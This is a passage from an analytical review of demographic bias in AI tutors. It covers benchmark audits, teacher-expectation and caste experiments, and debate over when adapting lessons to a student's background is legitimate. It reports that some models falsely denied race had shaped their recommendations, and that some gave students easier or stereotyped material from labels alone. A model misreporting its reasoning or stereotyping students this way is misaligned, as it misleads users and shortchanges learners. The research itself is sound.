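Showing the model only the student's work, without a label, isn't a clean comparison either, because writing carries traces of its author's background. Jadhav and colleagues relied on this when they used writing style in place of a label. It is less clear how often these traces distort a score. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) cites an earlier test of GPT-4 as an essay marker in which bias did not vary significantly with the writer's gender or first language.

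## What does a low estimate do to a student?

The audits measure what models write, choose or score, not what students then learn. No study seems to have measured how much learning a student loses because a model underestimated them, so the case for harm has to combine separate findings. These need to show that a low estimate changes how the tutor teaches and that the change slows learning. Research on human teachers suggests that a student who senses a low expectation may also do worse even if the teaching stays the same.

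### How tutors respond to a label

For *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao and colleagues scored whole conversations, including how the tutor handled mistakes. They tested five tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, TutorRL-7B (a version of Qwen with extra training in teaching), a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini. They gave the open models 907 mathematics problems and up to 500 questions each in physics and chemistry, and gave GPT-5-mini about 30 percent of these.

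Each question appeared nine times, each time with a different description of the student: female or male, native-born or immigrant, a native speaker of English or of another language, and low-income, middle-class or high-income. Five of the nine measures concern teaching: whether the tutor identified the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into smaller questions, left the student something to work out, and softened its corrections. The other four measure the structure of the conversation, such as the number of turns and the tutor's words per turn.

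A second model scored the teaching. To check its scores, three researchers scored 180 of the tutors' turns by hand, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. In one of these conversations, a student guesses the word "supercritical" for a state between liquid and gas. The tutor confirms the guess and asks why the state has that name, but then mentions the critical point, which is the answer. The researchers judged that this left the student nothing to work out, while the model gave the tutor credit for asking a question.

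The table shows the average size of the gap, *r*, across the five teaching measures and three subjects. The threshold for practical importance is 0.10.

| Tutor | Gender | Income | First language | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
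| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| All five | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The three largest gaps were all in physics: 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration in DeepSeek, and 0.21 for first language in GPT-5-mini. On average, though, the gap for immigration was no larger than the gap for income. Without DeepSeek, income and first language tie at 0.11, and immigration has the smallest gap, at 0.08. Zhao and colleagues' ranking of language and immigration above income therefore depends heavily on DeepSeek.

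It is also hard to tell how often the tutors treated students differently, because r leaves out questions where the treatment was identical. Suppose a tutor treats two groups the same on 480 of 500 questions. On the other 20, it helps the first group more on 13 and the second more on 7, by similar amounts. Then r is (13 − 7) ÷ 20, or 0.30, which looks like a large gap.

The published confidence intervals don't help, because they don't look like real bootstrap results. Half the width of each interval is 0.10 plus 0.4 times the size of r, up to a maximum of 0.28, whether the tutor answered 907 questions or 150. Real intervals usually narrow as the number of questions grows.

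The gaps also don't consistently favour one group. The income gap in how well GPT-5-mini identified mistakes was +0.35 in physics and −0.31 in chemistry. The first-language gap in how well DeepSeek broke problems into steps was +0.23 in physics and −0.19 in chemistry. The tables don't show which group a plus sign favours, but opposite signs mean that the advantage switched groups between subjects. The results suggest that the tutors reacted to the labels, but not that they taught poor students or immigrants worse overall.

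### The tutor's effect and the simulated student's

When a model plays the student, its behaviour could cause a gap that seems to come from the tutor. The main experiment avoids this by giving the label only to the tutor. The simulated student may react to a change in the teaching, but any systematic difference has to start with the tutor.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a separate test for gender. They told the student model its gender and told the tutor either the same gender or the opposite one. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps were larger when the two descriptions conflicted. Qwen's gap in mathematics rose from 0.07 to 0.24. They take this as evidence that the tutor's belief about the student is a major source of bias.

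The published averages don't show how much of the gap comes from the tutor. Suppose a tutor gives 0.08 more help when told the student is a girl, while a student model playing a girl draws 0.16 less help. If the tutor is told the same gender the student model plays, the effects partly cancel and the gap is 0.08. If the genders differ, the effects add up to a gap of 0.24. But both gaps would be the same size if the tutor's effect were 0.16 and the student model's were 0.08. Separate results for all four combinations of the gender the tutor is told and the gender the student model plays would show which effect is larger.

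Names alone also changed the tutoring. Zhao and colleagues used the names Michael, Jessica, Wei and Ji-Yoon. The gaps averaged 0.14 in physics, about twice those in the other subjects. Llama, which reacted least to explicit labels, had a gap of 0.21 in physics when both gender and ethnicity changed. Each group had only one name, so the gaps could come from the particular names rather than the groups.

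### Tests of products used in schools

Schools use these models through products that add their own instructions and safeguards. In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) audited one of these products, a mathematics tutor called LiveHint AI. Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutor, describes the audit in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The researchers ran the tutor on different underlying models and sent it messages from simulated students. They varied a baseline message by adding "I am Spanish", switching to Indian English, or putting in typos and slang.

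Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch to Spanish for the student who mentioned being Spanish, and to use simpler language and add explanations when a message contained typos or slang. The extra explanation may help some students, but typos are weak evidence of mathematical ability. The company does not report how large these differences were.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, tested tools that write behaviour plans for teachers. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the nonprofit gave MagicSchool and Google Gemini the same description of an aggressive student who struggled with reading, 50 times with names typical of white students and 50 times with names typical of Black students. The plans for the Black students were more punitive. MagicSchool could not reproduce the result. The test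 concerns discipline rather than the difficulty of schoolwork. A teacher would normally read the plan before acting on it, but could not notice the pattern from a single plan.

*Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, by the tutoring nonprofit UPchieve, found no statistically significant racial bias in the scores that models gave. But the scores changed with the wording of the prompt, and the models tended to agree with the user. UPchieve thinks this could introduce bias in real use.

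### False expectations in the classroom

The best-known evidence that a teacher's expectations can change a child's achievement is an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. Learning Spy's *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations* recounts that they gave the pupils of an elementary school a disguised IQ test. They then picked about 20 percent of the pupils at random and told the teachers that these pupils were likely to "spurt" that year.

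At the end of the year, the named pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. Most of the difference came from the two youngest grades. In first grade, the named pupils gained 27.4 points and the others 12.0. In second grade, the named pupils gained 16.5 and the others 7.0. In the older grades, the named pupils had no consistent advantage.

Those two grades had only 19 named pupils, so a few unusual scores could have had a large effect. The psychologist Robert Thorndike also argued that the test was unsuitable for young children. One group of first graders had an average starting reasoning score of about 31, which would imply that ordinary schoolchildren had a severe intellectual disability. If the starting scores were that unreliable, the gains calculated from them were unreliable too.

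Rosenthal himself tried to repeat the result at another school and found no effect, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021). Only slightly more than a third of the attempts to replicate it have found a statistically significant effect. This sounds like a refutation, but if expectations had no effect, only about one attempt in 20 should succeed. A small real effect would produce a record much like this one. For example, an experiment with 50 named pupils and 200 others would detect a true effect of d = 0.25 only about 35 percent of the time. (Researchers may also have left some failures unpublished, which would make the record look better than it is.)

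Estimates of the average effect vary widely. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin put it at d = 0.70 in 1978, while Stephen Raudenbush put it at 0.11 in 1984. Raudenbush also found that false information about pupils had little effect on teachers who had known them for more than about two weeks. A model that is given only a student's label is more like a teacher on the first day of school, when false information has the most effect.

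In *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, a review that many researchers now rely on, Jussim and Harber (2005) put the typical effect of teachers' expectations at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a rise of one standard deviation in the teacher's expectation would then go with a gain of 1.5 to 3 points. They conclude that such effects usually don't build up much over time and may fade, but that strong effects may occur among students from stigmatised groups. These are the students for whom a stereotyped estimate is most likely to be low.

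Much of the link between teachers' expectations and students' results may exist because the teachers are right. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, writes that four decades of research show teachers' expectations to be mostly accurate. This is less reassuring about models, because teachers base their expectations largely on months of a student's work, while a model may have only a label for the student's caste, race or income. The effects of a model's errors may also accumulate more, because the same model could underestimate a student in the same way every year, while a new teacher may form a different opinion. No one has tested whether this happens.

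Rosenthal and Jacobson only raised teachers' expectations, and telling teachers that randomly chosen children would fail would be hard to justify. A study of Italian schools by the economist Michela Carlana comes closer to measuring harm. Hoff and Pandey (2026), in *Caste in Stone*, explain that Carlana tested how strongly mathematics teachers in 91 schools associated science with men. The schools assigned classes to teachers roughly at random, and students kept the same mathematics teacher for three years.

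Girls scored worse in mathematics the more biased their teacher was, while boys' scores did not change. Carlana estimates that three years with a biased teacher accounts for about a sixth of the gap between boys' and girls' scores in eighth grade. Having such a teacher also made girls less confident in mathematics and lowered their chance of choosing an academic high school by 7 percentage points. The test given to teachers measured a general association, not what they expected of each girl, so it does not show how the bias affected the students.

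### Announcing a student's caste

The economists Karla Hoff and Priyanka Pandey and their colleagues have studied how caste affects behaviour in two decades of experiments in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. In the best known, Hoff and Pandey changed what the students knew about who was watching, not what a teacher expected. Boys in sixth and seventh grade solved mazes in groups of six, nearly always with strangers from other villages, and earned money for each one. In some sessions the experimenter revealed nothing about the boys, and in others read out each boy's name, village and caste, and the names of his father and grandfather.

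When nobody announced caste, high-caste boys and boys from castes once treated as untouchable solved about the same number of mazes. Announcing caste cut the low-caste boys' average by 20 percent, from 8.61 mazes to 6.90, but did not significantly change the high-caste boys' performance. In the second round, the most common score among low-caste boys fell from seven mazes to none, although they had tried to solve them.

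*Making Up People* (Hoff and Pandey, 2012), a study of 582 boys, found that high-caste boys also did worse in one condition. When the experimenter announced caste and every boy in the room was high-caste, they solved 26 percent fewer mazes than when caste was secret. Hoff and Pandey suggest that segregation reminded these boys of a social order in which they didn't need to excel. A prize for the winner alone raised output by 25 percent among high-caste boys and 28 percent among low-caste boys when caste was secret, but brought no improvement when caste was public. Low-caste boys in segregated groups with caste public solved 38 percent fewer mazes when competing for the prize than when paid for each maze.

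Mistrust may explain part of the drop. In an earlier paper, *Belief Systems and Durable Inequalities* (Hoff and Pandey, 2004), the caste gap disappeared when rewards depended partly on a random draw. In a follow-up experiment, boys chose between a sure payment and a larger one for solving a puzzle. When a person had discretion in judging success and the groups were segregated by caste, 67 percent of low-caste boys refused the puzzle, compared with 30 percent of high-caste boys. When solving the puzzle triggered the reward automatically, there was no significant difference.

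These experiments show that students can do worse without any change in their lessons, but the results don't apply directly to chatbots. An adult announced each boy's caste in front of other children, whereas a tutoring conversation is usually private, and the student may not know that the model has a label. The closest parallel is a model that repeats the label to the student, as Qwen did when it began an explanation by mentioning the student's prestigious college. Another open question is whether students trust a model to judge them more fairly than a person would.

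Hoff and Pandey also describe a model by Hoff and Joseph Stiglitz of how a stereotype can keep performance low. People are likelier to succeed at a task when they are confident, and confidence grows with the share of past attempts that they count as successes. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3 plus half of that share. For a person who counts every success, the share settles at the true success rate p:

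p = 0.3 + 0.5p, so p = 0.60

Now suppose an equally able person has absorbed a stereotype and dismisses a quarter of their successes as luck. Only 0.75p counts toward their confidence:

p = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75p, so p = 0.48

The lower success rate then seems to confirm the stereotype. A tutor that gives a student only easy problems could encourage this, because success on them is easy to dismiss, but nobody has tested that either.

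### When simpler material helps

Simpler teaching isn't always worse. Delikoura and colleagues explain why with cognitive load theory, which divides the mental effort of learning into effort caused by the material's own complexity, effort caused by the way a teacher presents it, and the work of fitting new ideas into long-term memory. Plain wording reduces the effort caused by presentation and leaves more for the other two. But if the simplification also removes the reasoning, the student no longer does the work that builds understanding.

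Take again the problem of making n/2 + 18/n as small as possible. The invented explanation for the low-income student tried several whole numbers and picked the best. A simpler explanation could have kept the idea:

> The product of the two parts is always 9. When two positive numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest when they are equal. So each part must be 3, and n is 6.

The difference appears when students next have to find the smallest value of x/2 + 9/x for positive x. A student who tries whole numbers will find 4.25 at x = 4 and may stop there. A student who knows that the sum is smallest when its two parts are equal will find that x is the square root of 18 and the smallest value is about 4.243. The student who tried whole numbers has no way to see that a smaller value exists, because the first lesson left out that idea.

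Whether a tutor should simplify often depends on the point in the lesson. *TutorMoments-Preview*, a dataset with 462 transcripts of human tutoring sessions, distinguishes moments that call for more support from moments that call for more rigour. A student may need an extra step while stuck and a harder question five minutes later. A tutor that decides based on a student's label will sometimes simplify at the wrong moment, even if the student needs help elsewhere in the lesson.

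A low first estimate matters less if the tutor soon corrects it, but a tutor that keeps to easy problems because of the estimate rarely gets evidence that would raise it much. Suppose a tutor estimates a 30 percent chance that a student is strong in algebra. A right answer on an easy problem, which 98 percent of strong students and 90 percent of weaker ones can solve, raises the estimate only to 32 percent. A right answer on a hard problem, which 70 percent of strong students and 20 percent of weaker ones can solve, would raise it to 60 percent.

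### The missing measurement

Studies of biased feedback often assume an effect on learning that they don't measure. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), for instance, models gave more directive feedback on writing with female cues, and emphasised technical skill more in feedback to male students. The paper states that such differences shape students' motivation and sense of competence, but its experiments compared only the text of the feedback. Tan and colleagues found that comments were vaguer and more flattering when the prompt called a writer Black, but they didn't measure how such comments affect students either.

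Trials with real students have measured learning, but not the effect of a biased estimate. *Tutor CoPilot* (2025) studied more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students from underserved communities to test an assistant that suggests what human tutors could say to students. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a mathematics topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes another trial, in which human tutors reviewed replies from Google's LearnLM before students saw them.

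These results are evidence against the idea that AI help generally harms disadvantaged students. They don't rule out that students whom the model underestimates benefit less, because neither trial compared a model that knew a student's group with one that didn't. The human tutors could also have caught some of the model's misjudgments.

A direct test would randomly assign students to a tutor that receives their background information or to the same tutor without it, then give everyone the same exam with no AI help. Zhao and colleagues used simulated students partly to avoid exposing real ones to biased teaching. But if a school's software already passes this information to a model, a trial could remove it for half the students without adding any new risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1, researchers would need about 1,570 students in each group, or about 3,100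 in all, compared with 165 in the LearnLM trial.

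## When is adapting to a student's background legitimate?

One obvious defence of the models in these audits is that they did what the researchers asked. In the generation task by Gupta and colleagues, a standing instruction gave the model the job of "helping to personalize learning materials", and the request asked for a solution that suited the student's "background and learning level". The model's only information about the student came from labels such as caste category, college, school language and income. A model that wrote the same solution for every student would have ignored part of the request.

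People usually assume that a speaker mentions a fact because it matters. If a head teacher tells a new tutor, "She's from a poor family in a village, so suit the lesson to her background", the tutor will probably take this as advice to start with the basics. A model that reacts the same way may just be following a hint. If so, the audits measure how models respond to such hints, and the results may not apply to a student who simply asks for help with a problem.

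Some labels, such as a place at an IIT, are evidence of prior attainment, so it isn't necessarily prejudice to give an IIT student a harder explanation than a state college student. But if the models used labels only as evidence of prior attainment, college should matter far more than family income. When GPT-4o-mini explained entrance exam problems to Indian profiles, the gap between IITs and state colleges was d = 0.17, while the gap between high and low income was d = 0.21.

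Weissburg and colleagues concede that their test resembles a first meeting, in which the model has to rely on superficial cues, and they think a tutor may correct itself as it learns more about the student. They define bias as any difference in treatment between groups, which would include useful adaptation. They leave open when accommodation becomes harmful stereotyping.

### Asking, or starting in the middle

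A good human tutor who knew only that a student was poor would ask what the student had already covered, or start at an ordinary level and offer to speed up or slow down. The generation prompts allowed a model to do either. In the ranking task, a model could reply only with its choice, but it could still have picked the middle level for every student. The prompts encouraged the models to use the labels but didn't require it. Gupta and colleagues recommend that educational products offer explanations at several levels and let the learner choose.

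An audit would need to recognise this behaviour, though. A readability formula gives a low score to a question such as "Have you used sines and cosines before?", whatever lesson would follow the answer. A model that asked only low-income students would seem to have written them simpler lessons, when it had really put off the decision. (Asking only them would still be unequal treatment, but a milder kind.)

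It is also hard to say what a neutral starting point is. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when they studied recommendations in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. They sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests for advice on where to study in the United States, or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others included features of a dialect, a reference that people associate with one racial group, or a plain statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black". The team then looked up the share of students or residents at each recommended place who belonged to the user's group.

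When a request gave no sign of race, GPT-4o recommended universities where 78 percent of students were White, on average, compared with 79 percent for White users. A White user could therefore leave out their race and get much the same advice, while a Black user who hoped to hear about HBCUs had to mention theirs. This may be partly because most American students are White, but the default still suited White users best. Writing an explanation for an unspecified student raises a similar problem, because the model has to assume what the student has already studied and how well they know English.

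Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a model should take identity into account when the user wants it to, fall back on neutral assumptions otherwise, and be open about what it did. The models they tested fell short of this:

- References to things that people associate with a racial group shifted the recommendations even though the user hadn't asked for that. Dialect alone had little effect on which places the models recommended, but it changed the reasons they gave. With the same concerns about cost and similar test scores, Hispanic users heard more about lenient admissions, which implies a lower estimate of their ability.
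- Models often denied that race had played a part when it had. Where Llama 3.1 405B denied it, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 12.4 percent Black, compared with 8.9 percent when it had no sign of race. Some denials were probably accurate, since GPT-4o mini's university recommendations were 11.2 percent Black in both cases.
- When users stated their race, the advice could be very narrow. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents.

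Teaching differs from advice about choosing a college because the right level for a lesson depends on what the student needs, not just what they would like. The choice of a college depends partly on where a student would feel at home, and race can matter to that, but it has no bearing on how to explain a capacitor.

In the audits, the student hadn't asked the models to adapt their answers, and some of the adaptations were plainly unhelpful. Weissburg and colleagues found that all the models they tested often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the request was in English. GPT-4o told a Christian student that plumbing was a way of looking after what God has provided.

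### Inferring ability from a group average

Suppose a tutor does want to use whatever information a label carries. The standard way to combine a test score with an average is a formula that Kelley published in 1947, which Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, set out for tests with a pass mark:

estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × mean

Here r is the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students rather than luck. The less reliable the test, the more the formula pulls the estimate toward the mean. Brennan and Lee use the mean of everyone who took the test. If a tutor uses the mean of the student's social group instead, economists call this *statistical discrimination*. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed this theory in the early 1970s to show that employers could treat groups unequally without any prejudice, because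 they knew too little about each applicant.

Suppose high-income students average 0.5 on some scale and low-income students average 0, where 1 is the standard deviation within each group. One student from each group scores 1 on the same test:

| What the tutor knows | High-income student | Low-income student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Group and a score, r = 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
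| Group and a score, r = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The gap for equal scores is always (1 − r) × 0.5, so it shrinks as the evidence improves. The gap in the counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues also shrank, which might suggest that the models were using accurate averages sensibly.

But a prejudiced estimate shrinks in the same way. If a model puts the difference between the groups at 1.0 when it is really 0.5, the three gaps become 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, which are twice as large as they should be but fall by the same proportions. Shrinkage shows only that the model gives some weight to evidence. Researchers have to compare the model's assumption about the groups with data on real students to find out whether it is accurate.

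GPT-4o-mini wrote simpler explanations of Indian entrance exam problems for disabled students than for able-bodied ones, while GPT-OSS 20B wrote more complex ones. Because the two models adjusted in opposite directions, the audits do show in this case that they can't both be relying on accurate averages.

### How little a label is worth

Even an accurate group average is little help in judging one student. In the example above, a randomly chosen low-income student would outperform a randomly chosen high-income student 36 percent of the time. If the groups are equally large, knowing a student's group reduces the typical error of a guess by only 3 percent. A short quiz with a reliability of 0.6 would alone reduce it by 38 percent. Once the tutor has the quiz result, knowing the group as well reduces the remaining error by about 1 percent.

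The quiz may be less reliable for some students. A mathematics test in English partly measures English, so it is a noisier measure of mathematics for a student who learned it in Hindi. Suppose the reliability, r, is 0.9 for English-medium students and 0.6 for Hindi-medium students, and both groups have an average of 0. Two students who each score 1 then get estimates of 0.9 and 0.6. The strong Hindi-medium student gets the lower estimate because the test is poor, and the remedy is a better test, perhaps in Hindi, rather than an easier lesson.

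A group label can also make estimates worse for some groups while improving them overall. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained two models to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep, and gave only one of them the patients' age group and sex. The labels reduced the overall error rate from 20.4 to 19.4 percent, but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60. There were only 123 of these women, so the increase amounts to about three more errors.

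A larger dataset covered deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race to the model's inputs cut the overall error by 1.4 percentage points but raised the error for Black men by 2.7 points.

This can happen because simple models add a separate effect for each label. Suriyakumar and colleagues constructed an example in which young men and older women have a disease, while young women and older men don't. A model without labels for age and sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors among 101 people. A model that adds one amount for being young and another for being female makes only 24 errors, but it makes them on the 24 young women, all of whom the first model classified correctly.

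A model could easily make the same kind of mistake with student profiles. It might raise its estimate of a student's ability if the profile includes "IIT" and lower it if the profile includes "low-income". But as in the college admissions example, the same result may be a sign of greater ability when it comes from a poor student.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using a group label. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as it would from a model without the label, and no group should do better by claiming to belong to another. They see this as a matter of consent, because people have no reason to disclose their group if doing so would get them worse predictions. Their medical models learned from patients' actual outcomes, whereas a general language model has learned about poor or Dalit students largely from what people have written about them, so there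 is even less reason to assume its averages are accurate.

### The objection that remains if the average is accurate

Suppose a tutor has no scores for its students but knows the true group averages, 0.5 for high-income students and 0 for low-income students, and uses them correctly. If it offers an advanced lesson to every student with an estimated level of at least 0.4, every high-income student gets the lesson and no low-income student does. But 34 percent of the low-income students are above 0.4, and 46 percent of the high-income students are below it.

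A low-income student who could have followed a lesson has a reasonable complaint if a tutor withholds it because other low-income students have low average results. Those results may come from worse schools. If so, a tutor that teaches less to every low-income student passes on that disadvantage and helps keep the average low.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also worry that a medical model that uses race may act as a "smoke screen", because it attributes differences in health to a fixed trait and so draws attention away from their causes. Similarly, if a village school has no physics teacher, people can wrongly attribute its students' low marks to their caste.

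One reply is that all judgment relies on generalising. When a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a tutor infers that the student added the numerators and added the denominators, because other students have reached the same answer that way. Even without social labels, Kelley's formula moves each student's estimated score toward the average for all students. So critics can't object to generalising alone, and must explain why inferring from caste or income is different from inferring from a wrong answer.

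Adapting to a student's wrong answer differs from adapting to the student's background in at least two ways. First, the answer is the student's own work, and the student can replace it with a better one. Second, a wrong answer about fractions doesn't affect how people treat the student later in life, whereas a Dalit student may meet the same low assumption from teachers, landlords and employers, so that small errors add up.

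Another reply is that lessons, unlike jobs, aren't scarce, so a wrong guess about a student does less harm. A wrongly rejected applicant loses the job, while a strong student who gets an unnecessary explanation of what a capacitor is loses only a minute. This is a good defence of adding material, but not of leaving material out or choosing easier problems, which can do the student much more harm.

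Ignoring a student's background can also do harm. A student whose school never taught trigonometry will not be helped by an explanation that starts with cosines. If a tutor had to choose one lesson for a whole district and could never get feedback, the district's average level might be the best guide available. But a chatbot can find out what a student knows by asking one question, so it rarely has to choose between stereotyping students and giving them explanations they can't follow.

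### Why identical treatment isn't always fair

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, make the general case against treating every group alike. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. But some differences matter. For example, an American shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap but may have to make an exception for a hijab.

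To test whether models recognise such cases, the team wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. In the other half, it treats them alike. Each model got two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + needless distinctions)

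Suppose a test has 1,000 questions where groups should be treated differently and 1,000 where they should be treated alike. A model that makes 600 correct distinctions and 200 needless ones scores 0.60 for difference awareness (600 of 1,000) and 0.75 for the share of its distinctions that are correct (600 of 800). A model that always treats groups alike scores zero for difference awareness, though it would look perfectly fair on many older tests.

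GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the older tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say neither sex was.

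None of the eight sets is about teaching, and four depend on value judgments that some people would reject, such as whether to make more effort to recruit Black managers. The results therefore don't show how a tutor should treat a low-income student. But Wang and colleagues also distinguish questions of fact from questions of value, which helps with the objection about the prompts. How much calculus a student has probably learned is a question of fact, and a group average may be relevant to it, while what the student should have a chance to learn is a question of value. A request to suit a student's "background and learning level" doesn't separate the two, so a model may respond to the first while its critics are thinking of the second.

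Wang and colleagues point to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should most benefit the people who are worst off as a guide to when unequal treatment is fair. By that standard, a tutor could add a lesson on cosines for a student whose school had skipped them, but couldn't drop the physics that needs cosines.

### Caste and school language at an IIT

All IIT students have passed the entrance exam, but Gupta and colleagues still found gaps in the explanations they got. Explanations for low- and middle-income students from disadvantaged castes were about 0.9 grades simpler than those for high-income students from privileged castes. Explanations for students from Hindi- or regional-medium schools were about 2.6 grades simpler than those for English-medium students. The 2.6-grade gap probably reflects a few extreme profiles, because the effect of school language across all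 colleges was only d = 0.14 to 0.26. That effect would be at most half a grade if the explanations varied as much as GPT-4o-mini's did on the exam problems.

The cut-off determines whether an entrance exam makes a group average irrelevant. Suppose two groups of applicants differ by half a standard deviation, and a college admits everyone who scores at least two standard deviations above the lower group's average. The admitted students differ by only 0.07 standard deviations between groups, because nearly everyone who passes in both groups scores close to the cut-off. If the college lowers the cut-off by half a standard deviation for the lower group, the gap among its students is again half a standard deviation.

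The IITs' admission cut-offs differ by reservation category but not by school language. Group averages therefore provide some basis for adapting to a student's caste, since SC and ST students may have entered with lower marks on average. They provide very little basis for adapting to a student's Hindi-medium schooling, because Hindi-medium students had to reach the same mark as English-medium students in the same category.

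Even for caste, the argument is weak in practice. An SC applicant who reaches the general cut-off can take an unreserved place, so the label doesn't show which cut-off a student was admitted under. The entrance mark would be better evidence, and last term's results would be better still. The moral objection is also strongest for caste, because the state lowers the cut-off to make up for a history of exclusion from education, and a tutor that teaches these students less works against that policy.

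There is a separate and better argument for adapting wording to a student's school language. Applicants can take the entrance exam in Hindi, so passing it doesn't prove that a student reads English easily. A model can reasonably offer plainer English to a student schooled in Hindi, but it shouldn't assume the student wants it, and the exam result gives no reason to make the physics easier.

The models did nearly the opposite of what the averages might justify. Caste on its own had almost no effect. In GPT-4o-mini's explanations of the exam problems, for instance, the gap between General and SC students was d = 0.00. School language had more effect, and with Qwen it affected more than wording. The published averages imply that Qwen chose mathematics problems about 0.2 levels easier for Hindi- and regional-medium students when it played the teacher, and about 0.4 levels easier when it played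 the student. These figures cover all colleges, and some of the gap may come from other labels in the profiles.

### A practical test

To distinguish useful adaptation from stereotyping, researchers would first have to separate a lesson's content from its wording. They could give a model a finished solution and ask it to rewrite the text for different students without changing the mathematics. If the model writes its own solutions instead, a marker could list the ideas a solution needs and check which ones each student's version includes. In the n/2 + 18/n problem, for example, the marker would check whether each version explains why the two terms must be equal or only tries out numbers.

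The test would also need a student without a label, as in the counselling experiment, and preferably one with an irrelevant label, such as "left-handed". Some models respond to almost any description of a student, so the irrelevant label would show how much of a gap comes from having any description.

The objection about the prompts is easy to check by varying the request. One version could ask for a lesson that suits the student's background, another could ask only for an explanation, and a third could tell the model to judge only from the student's work. If the gap appears only in the first version, the models were mostly following the hint in the request. If the gap remains in the third, the objection is wrong. At least one version should let the model ask the student a question before it teaches.

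Next, researchers could add test scores and tell the model how reliable they are. By Kelley's formula, a score with a reliability of 0.9 should shrink the original gap to a tenth of its size. If half of the gap remains, the model is giving the label too much weight, whatever the true averages are. Even if the gap shrinks to a tenth, the model may have started from a false average, so researchers still need to check its choices against real students.

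Suppose researchers tested IIT students from both kinds of school and got these invented results:

| | English-medium | Hindi-medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grade of English text that students read easily | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| School grade of the model's explanations | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Problem level at which students learned most | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Problem level that the model chose | 4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

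The simpler wording would match the students' average need, though a Hindi-medium student with excellent English should be able to turn it off. The easier problems would not match the students' needs, which differ by 0.1 levels, while the model's choices differ by 0.7.

None of the audits has made this comparison. Researchers could base it on the two conditions that Suriyakumar and colleagues propose, using learning as the outcome. They could randomly give low-income students a lesson that a model wrote for a low-income student, for a high-income student, or without a label, and then test what they had learned. The adaptation would be justified only if the students learned at least as much from the lesson written for a low-income student as from either of the others.

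## What reduces the difference?

The best-supported remedy is to give the model real information about the student. In the counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues, grades and attendance figures closed most of the gap. There is less evidence for the other remedies, because researchers have tested several of them only on tasks unrelated to teaching and have recommended others without testing them.

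### Leaving out the label

If a school's software adds a student's race or family income to every request, deleting that line is easy and removes the most direct cause of the gap, because the model can't respond to a label it doesn't receive.

Names can still reveal a student's group after labels are deleted, and models differ in how strongly they react to names. Llama 3.1 8B hardly reacted when Zhao and colleagues stated the group outright, but when they gave only names, its largest gap exceeded all of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini reacted less to names than to labels, so deleting labels would probably help more with GPT-5-mini than with Llama.

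Hints about a person's group may even produce more bias than naming the group. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues gave 11 models short stories about two people, each followed by a question that the story doesn't answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book an Uber, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "unknown". The implicit version calls them Person A and Person B, and mentions that one has smooth skin and the other has wrinkles. Other stories hint at caste, for example by mentioning that someone wears a janeu, the sacred thread of Brahmin men.

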